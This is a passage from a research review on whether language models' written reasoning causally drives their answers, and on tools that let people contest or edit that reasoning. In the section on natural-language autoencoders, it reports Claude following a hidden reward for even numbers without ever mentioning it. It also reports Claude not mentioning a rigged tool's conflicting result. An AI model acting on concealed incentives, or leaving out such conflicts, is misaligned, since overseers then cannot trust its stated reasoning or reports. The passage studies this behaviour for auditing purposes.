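Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used lookup problems built from invented words, which a model can't answer from memory. Take a made-up problem of the same kind. The prompt says that the mentor of Bralt is Mosk, the neighbour of Mosk is Tirn and the neighbour of Vepp is Dulo. It asks for the neighbour of Bralt's mentor. The test goes like this:

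1. **Clean run.** The model writes "Step 1: Mosk", "Step 2: Tirn" and the answer, Tirn.
2. **Changed run.** The experimenter changes one fact, so that Bralt's mentor is Vepp. The model writes "Step 1: Vepp", "Step 2: Dulo" and the answer, Dulo. The experimenter saves the activations at the tokens of "Vepp" in the first step.
3. **Swap.** The experimenter reruns the clean problem to the end of "Step 1: Mosk" and, at one layer, replaces the activations at "Mosk" with the saved ones.
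4. **Continuation.** The model writes the rest by itself.

The prompt and the first step still contain the name Mosk. If the answer depends on the content of that step, it should now be Dulo. If it is still Tirn, the swap made no difference. If it is any other name, the swap disrupted the model's work without redirecting it.

Some patching studies measure only how much worse a model does after the swap, which is weaker evidence because almost any damage to a network makes it do worse. Suppose the prompt contains ten names besides the right one. A damaged model that picked among them at random would output Dulo one time in ten. If the model outputs Dulo eight times in ten, the swap has almost certainly transferred the specific content of the step.

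Even so, the inserted name might attract the model for some other reason, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran several controls. The results are for Qwen3-4B:

| Control | Result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the same activations at a random place outside the step | 11.3% gave the predicted answer | Whether the name works anywhere in the text |
| Insert a name from another problem, absent from this prompt | 1% to 15% gave that name | Whether the model repeats any name it receives |
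| Make the swap after the model has answered | 0% changed | Mistakes in the code or the scoring |
| Swap the fact in the prompt instead of the step | 83% gave the predicted answer | How often a swap can redirect the answer at all |

### How often the stated step mattered

The researchers wrote 250 problems with two to six steps each and kept those that the model solved in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B. Swapping a stated step at the eighth of its 36 layers produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, close to the 83% for swapping the underlying fact. (The paper puts the ratio at about 96%, but 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93%.) Most of the steps this model wrote on these problems therefore helped determine its answers.

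The effect of swapping a step depended on the layer and was gone by layer 20. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think the model uses information about the step from its early and middle layers when writing later text, so a change in a later layer comes too late.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less than Qwen3-4B did, and much less on long problems. Swaps produced the predicted answer 54.8% of the time overall, but the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Someone who contests a step in a long chain from the smaller model will therefore often pick one that made no difference to the answer. The smaller model solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the right format, so its figures are less certain, particularly for the longest chains.

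Both models are small and from the same family, and the task is highly structured. Each step looks up one fact, and the experimenters can work out the consequence of any change. Code, law and essay marking lack this structure, and the models may use their written steps differently there.

### Does editing the text give the wrong rate?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the same steps in the text, deleted everything after them and let the model continue. For Qwen3-4B, this produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, 11.4 percentage points more than the activation swap on matched cases. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the swap worked in 14. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20.2 points for two-step problems compared with 6.6 for six-step problems. The researchers conclude that text edits make a model seem more dependent on its reasoning than it is.

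The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because some of the gap may arise from the swap being a weaker intervention than the text edit. A text edit replaces the name at every layer. A swap at layer 8 leaves the old name in the visible text and in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. Even swapping the fact in the prompt failed 17% of the time. The researchers also note that a text edit is visible to the model but a swap is not, and that their method cuts off part of a name when the two names differ in length.

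In Kang and colleagues' work on addition, by contrast, editing the text alone understated how much GPT-OSS-20B relied on a step. A wrong sum is easier to recognise than an invented name, although the name does contradict the prompt. Text edits can apparently understate or overstate a model's reliance on a step, depending on how easily the model can detect that the step is wrong.

### Having a concept is not the same as using it

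Researchers can also try to read activations without changing them, often by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some piece of information from the activations. In Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe on Gemma-2-9B predicted the nesting depth of bracket strings with 82% accuracy. Yet when Gemma had to name the next closing bracket, it got none right, so its activations contained information about nesting that it didn't turn into a correct answer.

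Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked at concepts that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, which researchers treat as concepts. For each question, they listed the concepts active at the answer in both runs, removed the shared ones from the direct run and measured

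Δ*p* = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, Δ*p* is 0.6. The study covered five open models with up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none, so the effect didn't come from removing features in general.

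But the amount of overlap was a very weak predictor of the size of the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median Δ*p* about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some concepts with large effects never appeared in the written reasoning, and some of what the models wrote was not among their most active concepts. So finding that an explanation and an answer share many concepts gives an auditor hardly any evidence that those concepts produced the answer.

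Wang and colleagues call Δ*p* a measure of the reasoning's faithfulness, which seems too strong. Their main test removes concepts from a run in which the model wrote no reasoning. It shows that the direct answer needs concepts that are also active after reasoning, but not whether the reasoned answer depended on any particular sentence the model wrote, which a person disputing that sentence needs to know.

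### Do later steps matter less?

Ye and colleagues claim that reasoning steps lose their influence towards the end of a chain. They altered one step in the text, deleted the rest and measured the model's confidence, meaning the lead of the right answer's score over the best wrong one:

loss of confidence = 100 × (lead with the original reasoning − lead with the altered step) ÷ size of the original lead

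Inserting an error into a model's written reasoning changes the text rather than the activations, but reading the scores inside the model can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. A result of 50 means the error halved the right answer's lead. On school mathematics, the average result was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented species, it was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma's negative result means that it became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning contained an error, even though it solved 99% of these puzzles.

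The differences between models are striking, but the evidence that influence declines late in the chain is poor. Ye and colleagues report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through, but the peaks in their table range from step 5 of 8 (63%) to the last step, where both Llama and DeepSeek peaked on the 16-step logic puzzles. The design also can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one it no longer needs because the earlier steps were enough, as the researchers acknowledge. I would not advise leaving a late step uncontested on this evidence.

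### Why one model scored both 77% and zero

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, also patched Qwen3-4B and found no dependence on reasoning whatsoever. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of the reference answer dropped. They then did the same at random positions and combined the two drops at each layer:

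mediation index = (drop at reasoning tokens − drop at random tokens) ÷ (sum of the two drops)

If the drops are 0.6 and 0.2, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. It counts as zero if the result is negative or both drops are tiny. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on 20 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, compared with 76.9% in the lookup experiment.

The scores measure different things, and the tasks differ even more. A model may already know the answer to a general-knowledge question, but it can find Bralt's mentor only in the prompt. The general-knowledge experiment also used facts and evidence from the dataset as its "reasoning", so it didn't test steps the model had written. A prompt without reasoning has no tokens that correspond to the ones being replaced, so it's hard to say what the swap put in their place. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a score of zero doesn't necessarily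 mean the model ignored the text, because the model may have moved the information to other tokens in an earlier layer.

Other parts of the paper also deserve caution. It reports that models almost completely bypassed their reasoning on questions about common misconceptions, but those prompts contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step" and no reasoning to bypass. Its results for Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error. The mathematics results are more informative. On 20 problems given to DialoGPT-large, an old chat model, the index ranged from 0 to 0.87, and five problems scored exactly zero.

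These studies find that dependence on reasoning varies widely between models and tasks, and that neither a correct answer nor fluent reasoning reveals it. They also find that it varies by layer. Swapping a stated step works in the early and middle layers, while removing concepts at the answer tends to matter most in the middle and late ones. That would make sense if a model processes a step in earlier layers and puts the answer together in later ones. Results on model size are mixed. Qwen3-4B depended on its steps more than Qwen3-1.7B, and Wang and colleagues found larger effects in larger models of a family, but Phi-4 scored far below the much smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which had extra training in reasoning.

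### Tracing where an answer came from

A patch tests one suspected cause at a time, while circuit tracing maps many. Its attribution graphs estimate how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not write down.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how an answer's apparent source can differ from its real one. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do arithmetic with a code tool. The right result was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A reader would naturally assume the number came from the tool.

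The attribution graph suggested instead that Claude had worked out the sum before it called the tool and then kept its own answer. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while Claude read the question, and when it wrote the final answer, they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output. Claude's answer was correct here, but the same habit could make a model keep an earlier answer after a user has supplied sound evidence against it. An attribution graph is an estimate, so an intervention should also confirm any conclusion that matters.

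### Editing a description of the activations

The rigged-tool case comes from a study of a newer method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. To intervene, a researcher edits the description, rebuilds the activation from both the old and new wording, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs.

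The researchers tried this on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end the second line with "rabbit", as the description at the line break indicated. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

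A second experiment is better evidence, because the edit didn't contain the new answer. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, and Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the same activations. It had evidently been responding to the reward, which no one could have proved from its replies alone.

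The descriptions are unreliable on details. They often mention quotations or names that don't occur in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes that recur over several tokens. A user who objected to one sentence in a description might be objecting to something the describing model made up.

### Making a model doubt itself

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used edited descriptions to influence whether a model stops to check its work. He trained a describer and a rebuilder for Qwen3-1.7B and took 200 correct solutions to mathematics problems. In each, he chose one paragraph break where the model had carried straight on and one where its next word was "Wait". The last part of a description predicts what the model will write next. The *doubt edit* replaced it with a prediction that the model would double-check, and the *continue edit* with a prediction that it would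 go on to the next step. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began by expressing doubt:

| Change at the paragraph break | Where the model had written "Wait" | Where the model had carried on |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random change of the same size | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |

Each edit pushed the model the way its wording implied. The random change also lowered doubt slightly. Without that comparison, the small drop from 8.8% to 6.5% might have looked like an effect of the continue edit.

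The results over whole solutions were mixed. Vitenko averaged continue edits from 35 places in one solution into a single fixed change and applied it at every paragraph break after the opening stretch. On a set of school mathematics problems, this made the output 45.8% shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points. Applying the opposite change made the model doubt more, but an average of doubt edits from the same places didn't reliably increase doubt at any strength he tried, perhaps because the model was already about to doubt itself there. He didn't test whether the descriptions were necessary or whether hand-written sentences would have worked as well.

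In 1,000 solutions where Vitenko did not intervene, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. In another 41% the answer was right before and after, and most of the rest stayed wrong. Checks seldom corrected anything in this model, even though a reply to an objection that begins "Wait, let me check that" may look like reconsideration. They still had some use, since the model did worse on hard problems without them.

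*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads the concepts that a model is about to put into words. The lens measures the average effect of each activation on later output across many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the resulting set of reportable concepts in a band of intermediate layers. An auditor could use the lens to find where a disputed concept is active. But this average shows only what an activation usually leads to, so the auditor would still have to change the activation in the disputed case to learn whether it affected the output.

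### Testing whether an objection produced the new answer

In the earlier contract example, the model counted 30 days from the date on the letter, 15 May, instead of from the delivery date. Suppose the user replies that the letter arrived on 18 May, so the deadline should be 17 June, and the model changes its answer from 14 June to 17 June. It may have recounted from 18 May or copied the user's deadline.

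An auditor could rewrite the message to say that the letter arrived on 20 May and the deadline should be 17 June. But those two dates don't fit together, and the mismatch itself might prompt the model to do the calculation. With activation patching, the visible message can stay as it was. The auditor runs one extra conversation in which the user says that the letter arrived on 20 May, and another in which the user says only that the deadline should be 25 June. Each supplies the activations for one swap in the original conversation:

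| Swap in the user's message | If the model counted again | If it copied the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date, from 18 May to 20 May | 19 June | 17 June |
| Proposed deadline, from 17 June to 25 June | 17 June | 25 June |

The second extra conversation leaves out the arrival date because swapping the deadline might otherwise transfer an arrival date too. By the middle layers, the activations at a later word can already contain information from earlier words.

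The auditor should also test the first answer. Replacing the letter's date of 15 May with 12 May should change the original deadline to 11 June. After a genuine revision, the same swap should leave the revised deadline at 17 June. Together, these swaps would show that the answer stopped depending on the letter's date and started depending on the correct one. The controls from the lookup experiment apply here too, especially making the same swaps at random positions.

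This test is only a proposal. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all studied first answers, with no user objecting to them. A model that recalculates from whatever date a user gives it would pass every one of these swaps, even when the user is lying about the date. Finding out whether a model can tell true objections from false ones still requires comparing how it responds to each.

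The method also needs a disputed point with a definite alternative and a consequence the auditor can calculate. The auditor can use it to test a date or a rubric item, but not a general judgement of an essay's quality.

A swap that changes nothing is hard to interpret. The model may have gotten the date from somewhere else, such as its own reply, where it had repeated the date, or the auditor may have picked the wrong layer. In Qwen3-4B, swaps at layer 20 would have made every step look irrelevant, including the three-quarters that mattered at layer 8. A swap that changes the answer is easier to interpret, but only if the new answer is the one the auditor predicted. Patching puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself, with one date in the text and another in the activations, so some of the resulting changes may be malfunctions.

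These interventions also take a lot of work. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made 851 swaps to test one layer of one small model, so covering all 36 layers would take more than 30,000. Translating activations into sentences requires training two more models first. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with public weights. An auditor with access would probably do best to find suspicious answers using ordinary objections and text edits, then patch activations only for those answers.

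## Do tools for correcting a model's reasoning help the people who use them?

Most people who disagree with a model can read its text and type a reply, but can't examine its activations. Researchers have built tools that let them do more with that text. Such a tool might make people feel more in control, help them find more errors, or make the final answer depend more on their corrections. It can do one of these without the others, so a study has to measure each separately.

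### Commenting on the reasoning or changing it

A physics problem in *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two main designs differ. Two objects weighing 10 and 6 newtons hang from a rope over frictionless pulleys, and a spring scale measures the tension in the rope. The model assumed that the forces balanced, calculated a tension of 10 newtons from one object and 6 from the other, and averaged them to get 8. The forces don't balance, because the heavier object pulls the lighter one up and both accelerate. They share the unbalanced 4 newtons in proportion to their weights, so the lighter one gets 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 newtons, and the tension is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 newtons.

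In a dialogue, the user would reply that the objects accelerate together. The model would write a new reply with its old answer of 8 still in the conversation, and might agree with the user but average the two tensions again.

With direct editing, the user changes the model's reasoning steps. In the published example, the user replaced the steps that led to the average with a statement that the objects accelerate together, and the model solved the problem on its next attempt. Zhou and colleagues say the user gave no computational hints. But the user also wrote that the net force is 4 newtons and that the objects share it according to their mass, which is most of the solution.

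### Turning a fact-checker's comments into edits

In *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a model reads retrieved documents about a claim and writes its reasoning, a verdict and a short explanation. The main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for this step. Editing a long chain of thought by hand is tedious, so a fact-checker writes ordinary comments and a second model makes the edits.

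In one example, the model judged a claim about a gun ban to be true. It had relied on an inauthentic source and had missed the difference between banning assault weapons and banning all guns. Suppose the fact-checker points out both mistakes. The system then works like this:

1. The editor, a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, decides whether each comment calls for deleting a step, rewriting one or giving general guidance. Here, it might delete the step that cites the inauthentic source and rewrite the one that confuses the two bans.
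2. For rewrites and guidance, the editor drafts several versions and another model picks the best. Deletions don't get this check.
3. The system applies the edits, removes the old verdict and adds the guidance at the end of the reasoning.
4. The first model continues from there and writes a new verdict.

Steps that the comments don't mention stay in place. That could be a weakness, because models can follow an old conclusion even after someone has corrected its premise, as Mouseli and Moayedi found with locked files.

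Sahnan and colleagues offer a proof that editing can do better than dialogue. A dialogue can only add text, so a mistaken step stays where the model can see it. They assume that as long as the step has any influence on the answer, it raises the expected error by some amount β:

lowest expected error with the step present ≥ lowest expected error with the step removed + β

An edit can remove β, the influence a reasoning step keeps after a user has refuted it, but even an informative comment cannot. The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the assumption that β is above zero. If a model disregards a step once a user has refuted it, β is zero and editing has no advantage over commenting. The proof also shows only that a better edit exists, not that the editor will find it. It doesn't cover products that drop earlier reasoning from the conversation, although the old answer would still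 be there.

### Did editing work better than dialogue?

Sahnan and colleagues tested the system on 987 claims from four fact-checking websites (ExClaim) and on 172 claims from the website Snopes that were neither fully true nor fully false (AmbiguousSnopes). GPT-4o-mini simulated the fact-checker. It had access to the published fact-check and gave feedback for up to three rounds.

The table shows two scores from 0 to 1, each given first for ExClaim and then for AmbiguousSnopes. The verdict score, F1, is high when a model gives each label to most of the claims it fits and to few others. The reasoning score measures how well the model's reasoning agrees with the published fact-check and covers its points.

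| Method | Verdict score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.17, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.27 |
| Dialogue | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.24 |
| Dialogue, with the model told to edit its own reasoning | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.20, 0.22 |
| Guidance added at the end, no steps changed | 0.26, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.29 |
| Full Co-FactChecker | 0.28, 0.32 | 0.36, 0.33 |

Feedback improved the model's verdicts. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the improvement, because its scores barely changed (0.17 and 0.22) when it revised using its own feedback. But the scores stayed low even with a helper that knew the published verdict.

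Co-FactChecker's lead over dialogue is less certain. It was 4 points on both sets of claims, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero (−4 to 12 points and −0.1 to 14 points). The lead also tended to shrink with larger models. On AmbiguousSnopes, it was 8 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2 points for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The fourth row of the table does not fit the theory well. The version in that row kept every mistaken step, as a dialogue does, and still beat dialogue by 2 and 3 points, so at least half of the lead came without removing anything. Placing the guidance inside the reasoning, just before the model continues, may matter more than deleting the errors.

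Removing or rewriting steps made a bigger difference to the reasoning scores. Part of the gap with dialogue arose because the researchers scored only the last turn, which often contains just a fragment of the argument. When they joined the reasoning from all the turns and had a model summarise it, the dialogue scores rose to 0.32 and 0.29, still 4 points behind on both sets.

Simply asking a model in a chat to edit its own reasoning did worse than ordinary dialogue. Yoo's *Co-CoT* (2025), a framework for collaborative reasoning, also relies on prompts. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper gives few implementation details and no experimental evidence that the framework works.

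### What the fact-checkers found difficult

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers then tried both designs, with three rounds of feedback in each. Overall, they preferred Co-FactChecker, said it took less effort and found its reasoning more useful, though several comparisons were ties. In the dialogues, they sometimes had to restate the claim because the model no longer took it into account. They rated the general usefulness of working with a model at 3.3 out of 5. With only five participants, these results are a first impression.

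The editor misinterpreted one participant's feedback and made the wrong changes, after which the reasoning went wrong and was hard to correct. After a similar mistake in a chat, the user can still compare their comment with the original reasoning, but the editor replaces that reasoning. Another participant took a couple of rounds to realise that the system was changing the existing reasoning. Sahnan and colleagues suggest letting people inspect the edits and recover from bad ones, which seems a minimum requirement for such a tool.

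Other problems remained in both designs. The model often treated the retrieved documents as enough to settle a claim when they weren't, speculated about the rest and resisted guidance. It also confused what someone had said with a journalist's interpretation of it. Fact-checkers then had to spend their effort on basic mistakes.

### Editing the reasoning like a document

In *Deep Interaction*, users change the text themselves, much as they would revise a document. The software compares the old and new versions and marks what the user kept, deleted, inserted or replaced. It then treats the text differently depending on where it falls:

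| Part of the reasoning | What the software does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Cuts filler and hides numbers | To make the model work through the problem again instead of repeating familiar figures |
| The edit | Puts it in bold | To draw the model's attention to it |
| After the edit | Removes everything except section headings | To stop the original error from carrying forward |

Another model condenses the result, and the software sends it back to the original model with the original question as a new prompt. The original model therefore starts again with the user's corrected reasoning as a hint, rather than continuing from the edited reasoning as the model in Co-FactChecker does.

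The clean-up isn't perfect. In the pulley example, the final prompt still contained the assumption that the objects were at rest or moving at a constant speed. The user's correction, a line later, contradicted that assumption, and the model evidently followed the correction.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. A model with access to a reference solution checked each answer and supplied the corrections. On 20,000 difficult science and mathematics problems, Qwen-VL-Max solved 54.2% at the first attempt. One round of dialogue raised this to 65.2%, fixing about 24% of the problems the model had failed, while one edit raised it to 74.9%, fixing about 45%. After four rounds, dialogue reached 80.4% and editing 86.7%. Editing also used about 40% fewer tokens.

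Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of more than 25% in successful corrections. In mathematics, for example, the share of successful corrections rose from 55.2% to 72.2%, a gain of 17 percentage points, or 31%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 gained between 11 and 13 points, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the smallest tested, gained less than 2. In the Co-FactChecker experiments, by contrast, the larger models tended to benefit least.

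It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from editing. According to the paper, the dialogue version kept the full conversation, but in the pseudocode it sends only the question and the latest feedback. A fair comparison would give both versions the same correction, and would also test that correction alongside the question in a new chat.

Most correction studies don't test whether a correction carries over to a similar case, but one did. The researchers gave models either the corrected reasoning or the full dialogue, along with a version of the problem with changed values. Accuracy was 58.8% with the corrected reasoning and 27.2% with the dialogue. When they repeated the original problem, accuracy was 92.0% with the corrected reasoning and 61.3% with the dialogue. The corrected reasoning was evidently more useful as a worked example, though models given it still failed on about two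 in five of the altered problems.

### Did the model use the correction or copy it?

The simulated corrections sometimes supplied the result, so a correct answer after an edit doesn't show that the model worked out what the edit implied. In a dialogue about a shrunken triangle, the model was told to change the sign of one coordinate, then that the other should be 3/2. It made both changes. This resembles Tran's trivia experiments, where models fixed far more errors when the user stated the answer.

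In another dialogue, the simulated user corrected the model with a false rule. The question included a graph of how the voltage of two power sources falls as the current rises. The model had correctly said that a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but it had apparently misread which line was steeper. The simulated user told it that a steeper line means a lower resistance. The model adopted this rule, kept its misreading of the graph and chose the right option. Someone who checked only the final answer would count this as a successful correction.

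The model that condenses the user's edits can also change their meaning. In a test with 617 edited solutions, another model judged the condensed version faithful to the edit 87.2% of the time. The final correction succeeded in 89.0% of those cases and in 69.6% of the rest. Faithful wording helped, but the model still got most problems right when part of the condensed version was wrong, so many of its successes probably didn't depend on every detail of the edit.

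Neither Co-FactChecker nor *Deep Interaction* systematically tested deliberately false corrections. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a wrong edit and write a plausible justification for it.

### Finding the error first

People have to notice an error before they can correct it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 125 undergraduates looked for mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One format was ordinary text. The other three presented the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a graph, with buttons for moving through it.

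| Format | Judged correctly whether the solution was right | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The second column of results is the most useful. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, better than any group's average. Guessing helps much less with finding the exact step, where scores were 19 points higher with the graph than with ordinary text. The differences in time between formats were not statistically significant. The paper also prints the same overall test result for all three measures, which is almost certainly a mistake, though its separate comparisons for finding the wrong step differ.

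The students could move through the reasoning but not change it, and no model responded to what they found. The results therefore support using better displays to help people spot errors in short calculations. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about whether the new formats also lead people to object to sound reasoning.

### Feeling in control without having more influence

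*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a tool that turns a model's reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can add, delete or rewrite parts of the tree. Hippo also stops to ask for information when the model seems to be guessing about the user's circumstances. Sixteen people each discussed two personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food, using Hippo for one and a plain-text version for the other.

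Participants could edit the reasoning in both versions, but they felt more in control with Hippo than with plain text (5.75 versus 4.19 on a 1 to 7 scale). With Hippo, they also found the reasoning easier to understand and were more aware of its assumptions. They were more confident in their own decision too (6.06 versus 5.06), but that difference was only borderline significant and was one of nine tested, so it may be due to chance. Satisfaction with the model's response did not differ significantly.

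One participant said they knew they could edit the plain-text version but didn't know where to start. Only four of the sixteen participants added their own experiences or opinions to that version. Even with Hippo, people rarely changed anything unless it asked them a question. The questions may have made it easier for them to contribute something relevant. That would be a benefit, but the ratings alone can't show that the final response depended more on what they wrote.

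Pang and colleagues do not claim that the feedback made the responses more accurate or more personal. Participants did see their own details in the output. One wrote that the friend tended to gaslight people, and the response included advice on handling that. This is some evidence that the feedback influenced the response, but a model can repeat a detail without changing its recommendation. Hippo also highlights links between the response and parts of the tree, but it finds them by comparing meanings, so a link doesn't show that the edited part caused the sentence beside it.

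The studies measured different things:

| Study | What people felt | Whether people found errors | Whether the answer followed their corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | Control, confidence and caution | Not measured | Not measured |
| Interactive formats | Clarity, engagement and satisfaction | Yes | Not applicable, since nobody could edit |
| Co-FactChecker | Preference, effort and how well the model followed feedback | Not measured separately | Partly, through accuracy after simulated feedback |
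| *Deep Interaction* | Satisfaction | Not measured separately | Partly, through accuracy after mostly simulated corrections |

The *Deep Interaction* user study found higher satisfaction with edits (8.5) than with dialogue (7.1), but it doesn't give the number of participants. Edits also produced more correct answers in the simulations, so the extra satisfaction may have been justified.

Hippo gives the best reason to worry that letting users edit a model's reasoning could raise their trust without giving them more influence over its answer. Participants felt more in control and more confident, but the study did not measure their influence. The results on trust were mixed, with seven people becoming more cautious about the final response, seven becoming less cautious and two reporting no difference. One participant trusted the response more after working through the reasoning because they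 expected it to match their feedback. That expectation is risky, because models in controlled tests often kept their old answer after someone edited the reasoning.

A direct test would give two groups the same editor but secretly discard one group's edits before the model writes its answer. If both groups felt equally in control, that feeling wouldn't be a reliable sign of their influence. Designers could also let users compare the model's answers with and without an edit, which wouldn't require deceiving anyone. In the pulley problem, an answer of 7.5 newtons in both cases would mean the user's correction wasn't needed. The user could then enter a false edit, saying that the 6-newton object is the heavier one. If the model accepts this even though the question states both weights, it is following edits without checking them.

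## Can a system be built so that a successful challenge must change the answer?

Developers can build a system that must use a correction when it computes its decision, instead of testing afterwards whether it did. The language model fills in a readable structure, such as a list of facts or a set of arguments for and against a claim. A fixed rule then computes the decision from that structure alone. Anyone can rerun the rule, and if someone changes an entry, the rule uses the new entry instead of the old one.

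Adding up the rubric marks in the essay example is a rule of this kind, and having a small program do the final calculation closed most of the gap that Somov and colleagues measured in *Breaking the Chain*. But most disputes involve reasons of different strengths that support opposite conclusions, and the rule has to weigh them rather than just add up marks.

### Arguments with scores

Computational argumentation is the study of formal rules for settling conflicts between arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a structure called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It has four parts:

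- a set of arguments, including the claim in dispute
- links showing which arguments attack which
- links showing which arguments support which
- a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument, which is its strength before anyone replies to it

A rule turns the base scores into final strengths, starting with the arguments that nobody has answered and working back to the claim. The rule in most of this research is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. For each argument, it first combines the strengths of the supporters (*s*₁, *s*₂ and so on) and of the attackers (*a*₁, *a*₂ and so on):

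support = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

attack = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

Either value is 0 if there are no such arguments. The stronger side then moves the argument away from its base score *b*:

strength = *b* + (1 − *b*) × (support − attack), if support is at least as strong as attack

strength = *b* − *b* × (attack − support), if attack is stronger

Suppose the school's cheating-detection software assesses the claim that a student copied, which has a base score of 0.5. The fact that her answers match another student's almost word for word supports the claim (0.8), while the fact that her earlier work was just as good attacks it (0.4). The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7. The school accuses students when the strength is above 0.5, so it accuses her.

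She replies that both students were quoting the set textbook, which attacks the supporting argument rather than the claim itself. If her reply has a strength of 0.75, the strength of the supporting argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The attack on the claim is now stronger than the support, so the claim's score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the school has to drop the accusation. No language model took part in the recalculation, so none could have kept the score at 0.7 by generating a new justification.

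### What the rule guarantees

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a contestable rule should have, and prove that DF-QuAD has both. The first is that raising the base score of an argument for the claim will not lower the claim's strength, and raising the base score of an argument against it will not increase that strength. The second is that the same holds for adding a new argument on either side.

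So the strength can't move the wrong way, but it can stay the same. Suppose the school also has a witness whose statement has a strength of 1. The combined support is then 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 1) = 1. When the student's reply cuts the first argument from 0.8 to 0.2, the combined support is still 1, so the claim's strength doesn't change. Freedman and colleagues write that changing the framework will have a measurable effect on the output, but their proof for DF-QuAD doesn't show this. They report that another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a strict version of the guarantee. It adds strengths instead of multiplying, so an argument with a strength of 1 doesn't stop the others from affecting the result.

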